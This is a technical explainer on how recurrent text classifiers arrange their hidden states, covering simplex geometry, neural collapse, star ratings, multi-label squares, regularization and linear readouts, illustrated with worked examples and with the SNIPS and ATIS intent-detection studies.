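This gives exactly $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally, and 1.4 for the half circle. Calculating it separately for small neighborhoods reduces the effect of curvature. Another measure, the correlation dimension, is based on the number of pairs of points within a distance $r$ of each other. When $r$ doubles, the count doubles for points along a curve and quadruples for points on a sheet, whether or not the sheet is bent. This method requires many points and a sensible range for $r$, because noisy states make even a thin sheet look solid at very small distances.

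### Deriving the simplex

The shape follows from the fact that softmax ignores evidence common to all classes. Subtracting the mean to get the relative score removes that common part, which in geometric terms projects out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$:

$$\tilde{s} = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)s$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Before the projection, each evidence word adds 1 to one score, so the steps for different classes are perpendicular. After it, the step for class $i$ has $1-1/N$ in entry $i$ and $-1/N$ everywhere else. Its squared length is $(N-1)/N$, and its dot product with the step for any other class is $-1/N$. Dividing the second number by the first gives the cosine of the angle between them:

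$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

| Classes | Angle between class directions | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | Segment |
| 3 | 120° | Triangle |
| 4 | 109.5° | Tetrahedron |
| 10 | 96.4° | Simplex in nine dimensions |

Vectors of equal length with these angles between them point to the corners of a regular simplex. A phrase made up of a single evidence word lands on a corner. Every other phrase has a score that is a mixture of the corners and the zero vector, so it lands inside, and the states fill the triangle rather than only its edges.

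For example, three classes could have the directions $u_1 = (0, 1)$, $u_2 = (-0.866, -0.5)$ and $u_3 = (0.866, -0.5)$, which are 120° apart. A ten-word phrase with five evid₁, three evid₂, one evid₃ and one "neutral" has scores (5, 3, 1). Their mean is 3, so the relative score is (2, 0, −2). The position in the plane is $5u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3 = (-1.73, 3)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 3, 0 and −3, which is the relative score multiplied by 1.5, so the position keeps all the information needed for the decision. One more evidence word for each class would change the scores to (6, 4, 2) but not the position, because the three directions add up to zero.

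This is an efficient way to store the evidence, and gradient descent also pushes the network toward it. For each training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for the others. These derivatives sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient for readout vector $r_i$ is this derivative times the final hidden state, so the gradients for all the readout vectors also sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the readout vectors, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls that sum toward zero.

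Now suppose that the $N$ readout vectors sum to zero and, because the task treats all classes alike, have equal lengths $\rho$ and equal angles $\theta$ between them. The dot product of their sum with any one of them is then

$$0 = \rho^2 + (N-1)\rho^2\cos\theta$$

which gives the same angle as before. In the trained networks, the readout vectors pointed toward the corners of the simplex. The equal angles depend on the symmetry, though. Real categories can be more or less alike, so a network trained on news may well produce an irregular tetrahedron.

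The error signal that reaches the final hidden state is a weighted sum of the readout vectors, with weights that add up to zero. With $N$ classes, the signal therefore always lies in the $N-1$ dimensions spanned by the differences between readout vectors, however many units the network has, and no training example directly pushes the final state in any other direction.

### The same simplex in other classifiers

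Feedforward networks also develop this geometry, which is called neural collapse. If training continues after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the last hidden layer comes to represent all examples of a class by nearly the same point. The points for the different classes form a regular simplex once their average is subtracted. In the recurrent networks, the angles between class directions are the same, but the states for each class remain spread out between the middle of the simplex and that class's corner because some texts contain much stronger evidence than others.

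A classifier doesn't have to use $N-1$ dimensions. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyzes networks trained with squared error, using a simplified model that treats the last hidden layer's activations as free variables. The target output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Adding a constant to every output changes this loss, so the network also has to get the average output right.

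If training puts little or no penalty on the readout's bias, the bias supplies the common part and the class averages form a simplex in $N-1$ dimensions. With a very large penalty, the hidden layer has to supply the common part, and the class averages become $N$ perpendicular vectors. As the penalty increases from a threshold toward that limit, the arrangement changes gradually from the simplex to the perpendicular vectors. Massion and colleagues also prove that centering perpendicular vectors of equal length, as was done with the scores above, always gives a simplex. For text classifiers trained with softmax and cross-entropy, the common part doesn't affect the loss.

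### Why star ratings need only a plane

For Amazon reviews with one to five stars, Aitken and colleagues found hidden states close to a plane, whereas five exclusive categories would take up four dimensions. A word that often appears in five-star reviews is usually fairly common in four-star reviews too, so evidence for one rating is partly evidence for its neighbors.

A line can encode five ratings if the position on it represents total sentiment and each rating has its own interval. The networks did use a line in a synthetic task where words differed only in sentiment. But reviews also contain evidence about how extreme the rating is, which total sentiment alone doesn't capture. "Okay" suggests three stars, while "awesome" and "awful" both count against three stars, one by suggesting a higher rating and the other a lower one.

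The invented numbers below show why this requires a second dimension. Each row lists one word's relative evidence for each of the five ratings.

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| okay | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| good | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| awesome | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

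Every row is a weighted sum of two patterns. The sentiment pattern (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) rises steadily with the rating, and the intensity pattern (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) is high at both ends. "Awesome" is 0.5 times the sentiment pattern plus 0.25 times the intensity pattern, and "okay" is −0.5 times the intensity pattern.

A review with one "awesome" and one "awful" has a sentiment total of zero, and so does a review with two uses of "okay". A network that stored only sentiment would end in the same state for both. But the summed evidence is (1, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 1) for the first review, which points to one or five stars, and (−2, 1, 2, 1, −2) for the second, which points to three. The network needs a second total in addition to sentiment to tell these reviews apart, and two totals are enough for any review.

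Aitken and colleagues built their synthetic ratings on this idea, giving words an intensity as well as a sentiment. Networks trained on these ratings used a plane, as did networks trained on real reviews. Relations among the classes can also override the $N-1$ rule outside text. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) makes this case for networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the possible answers have a structure of their own.

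### Why independent labels give a square or a cube

A comment can express both gratitude and joy, or neither. A classifier for such comments makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, usually by converting each logit $y_i$ into its own probability, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-y_i})$. Adding the same positive number to all logits makes every label more probable, so the part common to all logits can't be discarded, and $N$ unrelated labels take up $N$ dimensions.

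The simplest arrangement is one line attractor per label, with the lines at right angles. Two lines of limited length span a square, whose four corners stand for neither label, only the first, only the second, and both. Three lines span a cube. Aitken and colleagues reported this geometry for networks trained on their synthetic multi-label language, and found that networks trained on emotion tags also used a separate direction for each label.

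Counting alone doesn't produce the square, though. In the synthetic language, a word counts for or against one label, or is neutral. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the total scores for two labels after $L$ words. Each word can change only one of them, and by at most 1, so

$$|s_1| + |s_2| \le L$$

The reachable scores for a phrase of $L$ words form a diamond with corners at $(\pm L, 0)$ and $(0, \pm L)$. In a ten-word phrase, the first score can reach 10 only if the second is 0. Reaching (10, 10), a corner of the square, would take twenty words. The hidden states of an exact counter would therefore form a diamond. Aitken and colleagues explain why two labels need two dimensions, but not why the hidden states form a square when the scores form a diamond.

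One possible explanation is that the hidden state has a limited range. Suppose the network stores $\tanh(s/2.5)$ for each label instead of the score $s$. For ten-word phrases, the diamond's corner (10, 0) moves to (1.00, 0), and the midpoint of its side, (5, 5), moves to (0.96, 0.96), so the diamond becomes very close to a square. Each evidence word would also deflect the state less as the total grows, so measuring deflections near the edges could confirm or rule out this explanation.

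The way tanh networks learn may also contribute. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on various classification tasks. Networks with tanh units tended to take on the geometry of the labels, whereas those with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, kept more of the geometry of the inputs. The four combinations of two yes-or-no labels form the corners of a square, and the candidate state in a GRU passes through tanh. But the networks in the study had no recurrence, so the result is at best weak evidence about GRUs.

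For real comments, plain counting may be enough to explain how the hidden state reaches every corner of a square. "Thanks" could count toward both gratitude and joy, and a word that changes two scores at once moves the state diagonally. If a language has words for all four diagonal directions, the state can reach all four corners by counting alone.

### Many labels, few dimensions

Labels that depend on the same underlying quantities can share dimensions. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, trained recurrent networks to decide which side of each of up to 24 lines a hidden point in a plane lay on, making all the decisions at once. At each of 20 steps, the network received a noisy measurement of the point that had been passed through a fixed random network.

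The trained network's fixed points were spread over a two-dimensional sheet, whereas independent labels for the 24 decisions would have required 24 dimensions. Linearizing around these fixed points gave two slow modes, with all others decaying much faster. The network had stored an estimate of the point's position in the plane, from which all 24 decisions could be computed. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden states for three quarters of the plane also located points in the remaining quarter, with a median $r^2$ of 0.96 across five networks.

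Vafidis and colleagues' network developed the two-dimensional sheet when trained on noisy measurements, but not when trained on clean ones. With noise, the correct probability for each decision depends on how far the point is from the line, so the network has to track distances. Without noise, it only needs to track which side of the line the point is on. Synthetic languages with exact labels also lack this kind of uncertainty at the end of a phrase, but a network processing one word at a time still has to keep count, because later words can change which class is ahead.

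The shape depends on the loss as well as the labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) analyze a loss that sums softmax cross-entropy over each example's labels in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*. Because softmax again ignores the common part, examples with one label form a simplex, and the average state for examples with two labels is a scaled average of the two single-label states. With three labels, this loss would therefore give a triangle and points between its corners, while independent yes-or-no losses would give a cube.

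### Predicting the dimension from word counts

If the hidden state holds summed evidence, its dimension depends on how many independent patterns of evidence the words supply. That number is a property of the training data, so it can be measured without training a network. Aitken and colleagues measured it with latent semantic analysis, an older technique for finding topics in documents, which applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to a table of word counts.

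The table has one row per word and one column per class, and each entry is the word's frequency in texts of that class. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the table into a sum of patterns, each consisting of a list of word weights and a list of class weights. Each pattern's singular value measures its size, and the square of that value is proportional to the pattern's share of the variation in the table. The network is predicted to use as many dimensions as there are patterns with sizable singular values.

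Suppose each evidence word in the toy language appears four times per hundred words in its own class and once per hundred in each of the other two, and "neutral" appears equally often in all three. Subtracting each word's average across the classes leaves (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1), (−1, −1, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The singular values of this table are 3, 3 and 0, which predicts two equally important dimensions, as in a regular triangle.

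Without the subtraction, a third pattern would appear, in which all the classes have the same weight. This pattern reflects words that are common in every class, such as "the". It corresponds to the direction $(1,1,1)$, which softmax ignores, so it should not count toward the dimension.

For the five star-rating words listed earlier, the decomposition gives only two nonzero singular values. The sentiment pattern accounts for 59% of the variation and the intensity pattern for 41%. Five unrelated categories with one evidence word each would give four equal singular values. Aitken and colleagues found the same difference in real datasets. The counts indicated $N-1$ dimensions for distinct news categories and about two for star ratings, matching the trained networks.

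The prediction is strong evidence for the counting account because it uses nothing from the networks it predicts. However, real word counts never give singular values of exactly zero, so someone has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore. A rare word can also decide a review's class but contribute little to a table of counts. The table also omits word order, so the prediction would miss any dimension that a network uses for context.

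Later work on language models uses a similar calculation. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) starts from a table of which tokens can follow which contexts. Assuming the model can place each context anywhere, the SVD of a matrix derived from this table gives the angles and lengths of the token and context vectors. When each context has exactly one possible continuation, the result is again the simplex. When the table contains every possible set of $k$ continuations, the token vectors still form a simplex, and each context vector points along the sum of the vectors for its permitted tokens. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to the meanings that such vectors represent. Both papers describe the final arrangement of the vectors, not how a recurrent network builds up its state token by token.

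### How regularization flattens the shape

The dimension depends on regularization as well as word counts. Aitken and colleagues varied the strength of L2 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When they increased the penalty for four-class news, the tetrahedron collapsed into a two-dimensional square.

A linear readout can still pick out all four corners of a square. Two dimensions are enough for any number of classes if the evidence in every text is one-sided, because each class can have its own direction in the plane. When the evidence is mixed, however, the readout can choose a class that doesn't have the highest score. For example, if the four class directions are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a text with scores (4, 3, 2, 0) puts the state at (1, 2), because the evidence for the first two classes nearly cancels. The readout then chooses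 class 3, although classes 1 and 2 both have higher scores. With a tetrahedron, it would choose class 1.

Theoretical work on feedforward classifiers shows why a penalty on weights can still favor fewer dimensions. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that the arrangement associated with neural collapse does not minimize the regularized loss in networks with enough layers and classes. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. When the number of classes is even, their lower-loss arrangement places classes in opposite pairs, with the pairs at right angles to one another, so four classes form a square.

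This is because the penalty depends on how many matrices the network multiplies. If $m$ matrices multiply to give the logits, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the logit matrix's singular values, each raised to the power $2/m$. If the correct class must lead every other class by at least 1, the logit matrix has three singular values of 1 for a tetrahedron and two singular values of 2 for a square. The penalties below are calculated from that rule.

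| Matrices multiplied | Tetrahedron | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.83 |

With more matrices, the size of each singular value matters less and the number of them matters more. At four matrices, the square becomes cheaper, and it also fits the labels better because it separates opposite classes by 2. This agrees with a theorem by Garrod and Keating, which rules out the simplex as the best solution for four or more classes when there are at least three layers of weights above the freely chosen features. (The features themselves are the fourth matrix.)

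Networks often end up with a simplex anyway. Garrod and Keating show that when the penalty is small, gradient descent can settle on a simplex even though better solutions exist, and that in wide networks, more weight settings produce a simplex than a flatter shape. In the experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers all favored fewer dimensions.

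The calculation doesn't carry over directly to recurrent networks, although the resemblance to the collapsed tetrahedron is striking. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every token, so the penalty includes that matrix only once, however often the network multiplies by it. The matrix also has to preserve evidence over the whole text, a requirement that isn't part of the feedforward theory.

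### Unequal classes

The derivation of the regular simplex assumed that all classes are treated alike in training, which requires roughly equal numbers of examples from each class. In principle, unequal class frequencies should change only the prior and not how each evidence word moves the hidden state, so the simplex would keep its shape.

In training with regularization, however, the lengths and angles of the class averages become unequal when some classes have more examples than others, according to earlier findings that Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarize in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*. In extreme cases, the rarest classes can become indistinguishable from one another in the last layer, which would reduce the number of dimensions. Ma, Yang and colleagues also prove that, for examples with several labels, imbalance replaces the simple average found by Li and colleagues with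 one weighted by how often each label occurs.

The toy language is slightly unbalanced because ties go to the lower-numbered class. Of the 286 possible score vectors for ten-word phrases with three classes, 108 belong to class 1, 94 to class 2 and 84 to class 3, so drawing evenly from these vectors gives the classes 38%, 33% and 29% of the examples. This imbalance evidently leaves the triangle intact, but it is far too mild to show what happens to a class that makes up only one example in a hundred.

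## How does a linear readout divide the hidden states into classes?

When a network stores relative evidence as a position in a triangle, the readout turns that position into an answer by dividing the space of hidden states into decision regions, one for each class. A linear readout can make only certain divisions, and this limit may explain some of the shapes that trained networks develop.

### Flat boundaries and convex regions

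The network chooses the class with the largest logit. Classes $i$ and $j$ tie where $r_i \cdot h + b_i = r_j \cdot h + b_j$, which rearranges to

$$(r_i - r_j)\cdot h + b_i - b_j = 0$$

The states that satisfy this equation form a flat surface, or a straight line if the hidden states lie in a plane. Class $i$ has the larger logit on one side and class $j$ on the other. The decision region of class $i$ is the set of states on class $i$'s side of its boundary with every other class.

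Every decision region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two states in the region stays inside it. Along this segment, the lead of class $i$ over any other class changes at a constant rate, so a lead that is positive at both ends is positive everywhere in between. A linear readout therefore can't assign both ends of a line to one class and the middle to another. For example, a network that stored only a review's total sentiment, as a position on a straight line, could not separate strongly worded reviews from mild ones, because the strongly worded reviews would lie at both ends.

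The three class directions from before, $u_1 = (0, 1)$, $u_2 = (-0.866, -0.5)$ and $u_3 = (0.866, -0.5)$, can serve as readout vectors without biases. The earlier example phrase, with five evid₁, three evid₂ and one evid₃, then has logits of 3, 0 and −3. Class 1 leads class 2 by 3, and each further evid₂ reduces that lead by 1.5. Two more put the state on the boundary between the two classes, as they should, because both counts are then five.

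These readout vectors have equal lengths, so the readout assigns the state to the class whose vector is closest to it in direction. In a regular triangle, this is also the class with the nearest corner, which is how Aitken and colleagues describe the decisions of their trained networks. Unequal lengths rotate the boundaries. For example, doubling the length of $u_3$ turns the boundary between classes 1 and 3 by about 11° and enlarges the region of class 3.

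Biases shift boundaries without rotating them. Suppose class 1 is nine times as common as class 3 and the biases encode this prior, so that $b_1 - b_3$ is ln 9, or 2.20. The boundary between the two classes then moves 1.27 units toward the class 3 corner, and offsetting this shift takes about one and a half extra evid₃ words.

Without biases, all the logits are zero at the origin, so every boundary passes through it. Multiplying a hidden state by a positive number then changes the network's confidence but not the class it chooses, so halving every stored total would leave the choice unchanged. With biases, shrinking the state toward the origin eventually moves it into the region of the class with the largest bias, so that class becomes the default when evidence is weak.

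### Classes that can never win

A readout may leave a class with no region. If there are no biases and one class's readout vector is a weighted average of the others, its logit is the same weighted average of the other logits, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, extended this analysis to readouts with biases and searched for such classes in 150 public models. Each class in these models is a token, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. They found no such tokens in the seven language models. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had some, but the affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

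A network with $N$ classes arranged as a simplex avoids the problem, because no corner of a simplex is an average of the others. The problem can arise when classes share dimensions, as ordered classes do.

Suppose a network labels reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and its hidden state is a position $s$ on a straight line through the origin. Without biases, each logit is a constant times $s$. The class with the largest constant has the highest logit when $s$ is positive, and the class with the smallest constant has the highest logit when $s$ is negative. The line can therefore separate only two classes, however many the readout has. If the constants for negative, neutral and positive are −1, 0 and 1, the neutral logit is always halfway between the other two, so it is never the highest on its own.

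A bias solves this. If the three logits are $-s$, $b$ and $s$, the neutral class wins whenever $s$ is between $-b$ and $b$. The same method works for five star ratings. For ten-word phrases with scores from −10 to 10, dividing the range into five equal intervals puts the boundaries at −6, −2, 2 and 6. The following logits produce exactly those boundaries:

| Rating | Logit | Wins when $s$ is |
|---|---|---|
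| 1 star | $-2s - 8$ | below −6 |
| 2 stars | $-s - 2$ | between −6 and −2 |
| 3 stars | $0$ | between −2 and 2 |
| 4 stars | $s - 2$ | between 2 and 6 |
| 5 stars | $2s - 8$ | above 6 |

With biases, the size of the hidden state matters. Grivas and colleagues point out that a class's region can then exist but lie outside the range of states the network produces. In this example, a network whose position stayed within ±5 could not predict one star or five stars.

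Statistical models for ordered classes use a similar arrangement. In *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019) train a network to produce a single number and use ordered thresholds to divide that number's range into classes. The thresholds play the same role as the biases in the table. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that the class averages in such models fall on one line in rank order, whereas in ordinary classification they would form a simplex.

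A network can also create a middle class without biases if its states avoid the origin. With readout vectors (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), a state at $(s, b)$ gives the logits $-s$, $b$ and $s$, so the second coordinate replaces the bias. The states can also lie on a curve around the origin, such as a half circle with the most negative phrases at the left end, balanced phrases at the top and the most positive phrases at the right end. Three readout vectors of equal length, 60° apart, can divide this half circle into three equal arcs, and five vectors 36° apart can divide it into five.

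### The bent curve in the sentiment-only task

Aitken and colleagues found such a curve in networks trained on a synthetic language with three words. "Good" adds 1 to a phrase's score, "bad" subtracts 1, and "neutral" adds nothing. With three classes, a phrase of $L$ words is labeled neutral if its score is between $-L/3$ and $L/3$. With five classes, each class covers one fifth of the range of scores.

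As the trained network read a phrase, its state moved from its starting point onto a curve that bent around the origin of a plane. The readout vectors, spread at even angles, divided the curve into segments, with the classes in the correct order. This curve is the line that networks use when words differ only in sentiment; the line bends when there are more than two classes.

The readout in these synthetic experiments had no biases, which would explain why the curve avoids the origin. This is an inference from the geometry, and Aitken and colleagues do not report testing it. Training the same networks with biases would be one way to test it. The final states could then lie on a straight line through the origin, although training might still produce a bend for another reason.

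The missing biases don't explain the bend, because states on a straight line that misses the origin could also be separated without biases. For three classes, a network can produce such a line if every word adds 1/3 to the second coordinate, and "good" and "bad" also add 1 and −1 to the first. After $t$ words the state is $(s, t/3)$, and with the three readout vectors above, the neutral class scores highest when $s$ is between $-t/3$ and $t/3$. This matches the labelling rule at every phrase length, apart from ties at the boundaries.

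In this construction, "neutral" moves the state a short way along the readout vector of the neutral class. Aitken and colleagues observed the same tendency in their trained networks. However, each word in the construction causes the same deflection everywhere, whereas the deflections in the trained networks depended strongly on the current state. This dependence is necessary when the states lie on a curve. On the half circle, for example, "good" has to move the state up at the left end, to the right at the top and down at the right end. The position along the curve can still record the running score, but the network does not add a fixed vector for each word.

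With three classes, the fixed points formed a bent line with a small two-dimensional patch near the neutral readout vector, and with five classes they were spread much more widely over the plane.

Aitken and colleagues left out the biases only in the synthetic experiments, so missing biases can't explain why networks trained on real star ratings use a plane.

### Seven intents in four or five dimensions

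The categorical networks described so far store evidence in a continuous sheet or solid of approximate fixed points. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found something different in networks that sort requests by intent. They used SNIPS, a collection of 14,484 requests written for English voice assistants. Each request has one of seven about equally common intents, such as playing music, rating a book or asking about the weather.

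The same team's longer study, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, covers vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, with ten training runs for each combination of layer sizes. Seven exclusive classes should need six dimensions. With 10-dimensional word vectors and 20 hidden units, four principal components explained 95% of the variance in the GRU and the vanilla RNN, and five did in the LSTM. The number of components varied with cell type and layer sizes, and was often below six without any loss of accuracy.

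The 95% threshold doesn't explain the difference, because each of the six directions in a regular simplex with seven classes would hold about 17% of the variance, and five would hold only 83%. A weight penalty can flatten a simplex, but the researchers didn't use one for SNIPS, although they did stop training early. The reason may be the requests themselves, since classes can share dimensions if each text contains evidence for only one class, as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" does. Requests that mixed words from several intents would show whether the missing dimensions matter.

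With fewer dimensions, the readout can still give every class a region, but it can't produce every ranking of the classes. Grivas and colleagues show that four classes in a plane allow only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. For seven classes, the same counting rule gives 1,512 of 5,040 rankings in four dimensions and 3,600 in five, assuming the readout has no biases and the states stay strictly within those dimensions. Such a network might therefore choose the right intent but be unable to rank the other intents correctly.

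The final hidden states formed seven compact clusters at similar distances from the starting state. In a GRU with 16 units, for example, the cluster centers were at an average distance of 4.75 from the starting state, while the points in a cluster were at an average distance of 0.75 from its center. The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are by comparing each point's distance to the rest of its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that a point lies between two clusters. Final states scored between 0.72 and 0.81, depending on the network. Including the states from earlier in each request lowered the score to about 0.5, as one would expect if the state starts near the middle and moves outward.

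Each readout vector pointed toward the center of one cluster. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the center averaged between 0.93 and 0.96 (a cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18°). On SNIPS, each cluster therefore lay well inside the region of its own class, which made the classes easy to separate.

The fixed points were few and separate. Some were stable, so nearby states moved toward them. The rest were saddles, which attract the state along most directions but repel it along at least one.

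| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one repelling direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks had a stable point for each of the seven intents. The GRU with 16 units had only three, so if it ran without input for long enough and its state always settled at a stable point, some requests with different intents would end up at the same one. The network can still classify them because it answers as soon as the request ends. On such short texts, it doesn't need the long-lasting storage that a slow manifold provides, though the drift between the fixed points may also be slow enough to preserve graded totals for a while.

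### Rare intents and two ways to fail

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* also covers ATIS, a collection of 5,871 requests for flight information, about 74% of which have the intent "flight". The researchers trained a GRU with 64 units and analyzed the 16 intents that appeared in both the training and test data. The hidden states occupied nine dimensions by the 95% criterion.

The network classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly. Always answering "flight" would have given 71%. The table shows that performance varied widely across intents. F1 combines precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) with recall (the share of an intent's requests that the network finds). The cosine is that of the angle between the readout vector and the center of the intent's final states.

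| Intent | Training requests | Test requests | F1 | Silhouette | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| airfare | 423 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| ground_service | 255 | 36 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| airline | 157 | 38 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| abbreviation | 147 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| flight_time | 54 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
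| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| flight+airfare | 21 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| airport | 20 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| distance | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| city | 19 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| ground_fare | 18 | 7 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| capacity | 16 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| flight_no | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

The five most common intents had distinct clusters and well-aligned readout vectors. Among the rarer intents, the study distinguishes poor clustering, where an intent's final states are mixed with those of other intents, from poor alignment, where the readout vector points away from the states it should select.

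"Meal", "distance" and "city" lacked both distinct clusters and well-aligned readout vectors, and the network identified none of the six requests about meals. "Flight_no" had a distinct cluster but a poorly aligned readout vector, and the network identified only two of its eight requests. The states for "aircraft" were on average closer to another cluster than to each other, but its readout vector was well aligned and its F1 was 0.71.

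Across the 16 intents, the correlation with F1, calculated from the table, is 0.83 for the cosine and 0.52 for the silhouette score. Alignment therefore tracked performance more closely than clustering did, but there were too few test requests to draw much from the difference. Nine of the intents had 12 or fewer test requests each, and 62 between them. If a model finds two of an intent's eight requests, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. "Flight_time" had a single test request, so its perfect F1 is weak evidence of performance. Its silhouette score of 0.00 is uninformative, because the score for a cluster with one point is zero by convention.

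The network can perform poorly on a class that has good values on both measures, because neither measure counts states from other classes that fall into that class's region. For example, "quantity" has good values on both, and the network found all three of its requests, but it also gave the label to five requests with other intents.

A more basic problem with the cosines is that they can change a great deal while every decision stays the same. This can happen when the same vector is added to every readout vector, which changes all the logits equally. In the three-class example, the first readout vector is (0, 1) and points at its corner of the triangle. Adding (3, 0) to all three vectors turns it into (3, 1) and lowers its cosine from 1 to 0.32. The cosine also leaves out the biases, which could matter when "flight" dominates the training data. A better measure of a readout's success is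 the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. This difference includes the biases and doesn't change when all the readout vectors shift together. The choice of measure matters in practice because *Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2025) proposes clustering and readout alignment as measures of bias in intent classifiers.

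Other work on classes of unequal size supports the distinction between the two failures. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks learned useful features from unbalanced data but recognized rare classes well only after a new readout was trained with the classes balanced. *Space Alignment Matters* (2025) compares normally trained image classifiers with ones trained to increase or decrease the alignment between class averages and readout vectors. It concludes that misalignment is a central obstacle when class sizes are unequal, not just a side effect.

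*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the readout vectors of the rare classes become identical. The term $(r_i - r_j)\cdot h$ in the boundary equation is then zero for any two of those classes, so the hidden state can't affect the choice between them.

A direct test for "flight_no" would be to freeze the GRU and train a new readout on its hidden states. If the new readout found most of the requests in a larger test set, the original network had stored the necessary information but its readout could not use it.

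### Class information that the readout cannot use yet

The same gap can appear within a single sequence. In *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2020) trained a vanilla RNN with 200 units to recognize handwritten digits. The network received each 28-by-28-pixel image one row at a time and classified it after the last row, with a little over 93% accuracy on the test images.

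The researchers plotted the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep nearby points together. The hidden states already contained some information about the class after only four rows, when the plot showed one cluster of mostly sixes, another of sixes and twos, and a third of the other digits. The clusters became more precise with further rows.

Horoi and colleagues then tested whether the readout could use it. They showed the network the first rows of each image and applied the readout either immediately or after adding enough blank rows to bring the total to 28. Accuracy was much higher with the blank rows, however many real rows the network had seen. The blank rows contained no further pixels of the digit, so the improvement came from how the network updated its hidden state while reading them.

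When the researchers added blank rows after complete images, accuracy fell sharply at once, then rose and fell in a recurring pattern as they added up to 500 rows. They took this as a sign of oscillation. The network's state kept changing during the blank input, whereas an ideal evidence counter would have kept the same state and given the same answer in both experiments.

If the hidden states oscillate, a fixed linear readout can fail even though the classes remain separable. Suppose the states of two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the readout compares the first coordinate with zero, and each blank row rotates the states by 10°. After nine rows, both states lie on the boundary. After 18 rows, they have swapped places and every answer is wrong. After 36 rows, they have returned to their starting positions and every answer is right again. The distance between the two states never changes,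 so a new readout trained for any particular row would separate them perfectly.

Training allows this behavior because it requires the states to be in the correct decision regions only after row 28. A network can meet this requirement by holding its total on a line attractor or by moving its states into those regions just in time.

t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are, and a cluster in its plot may not be separable by a flat boundary in the full hidden-state space. Training a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the hidden states after each row would show how much class information a linear readout could extract at that point.

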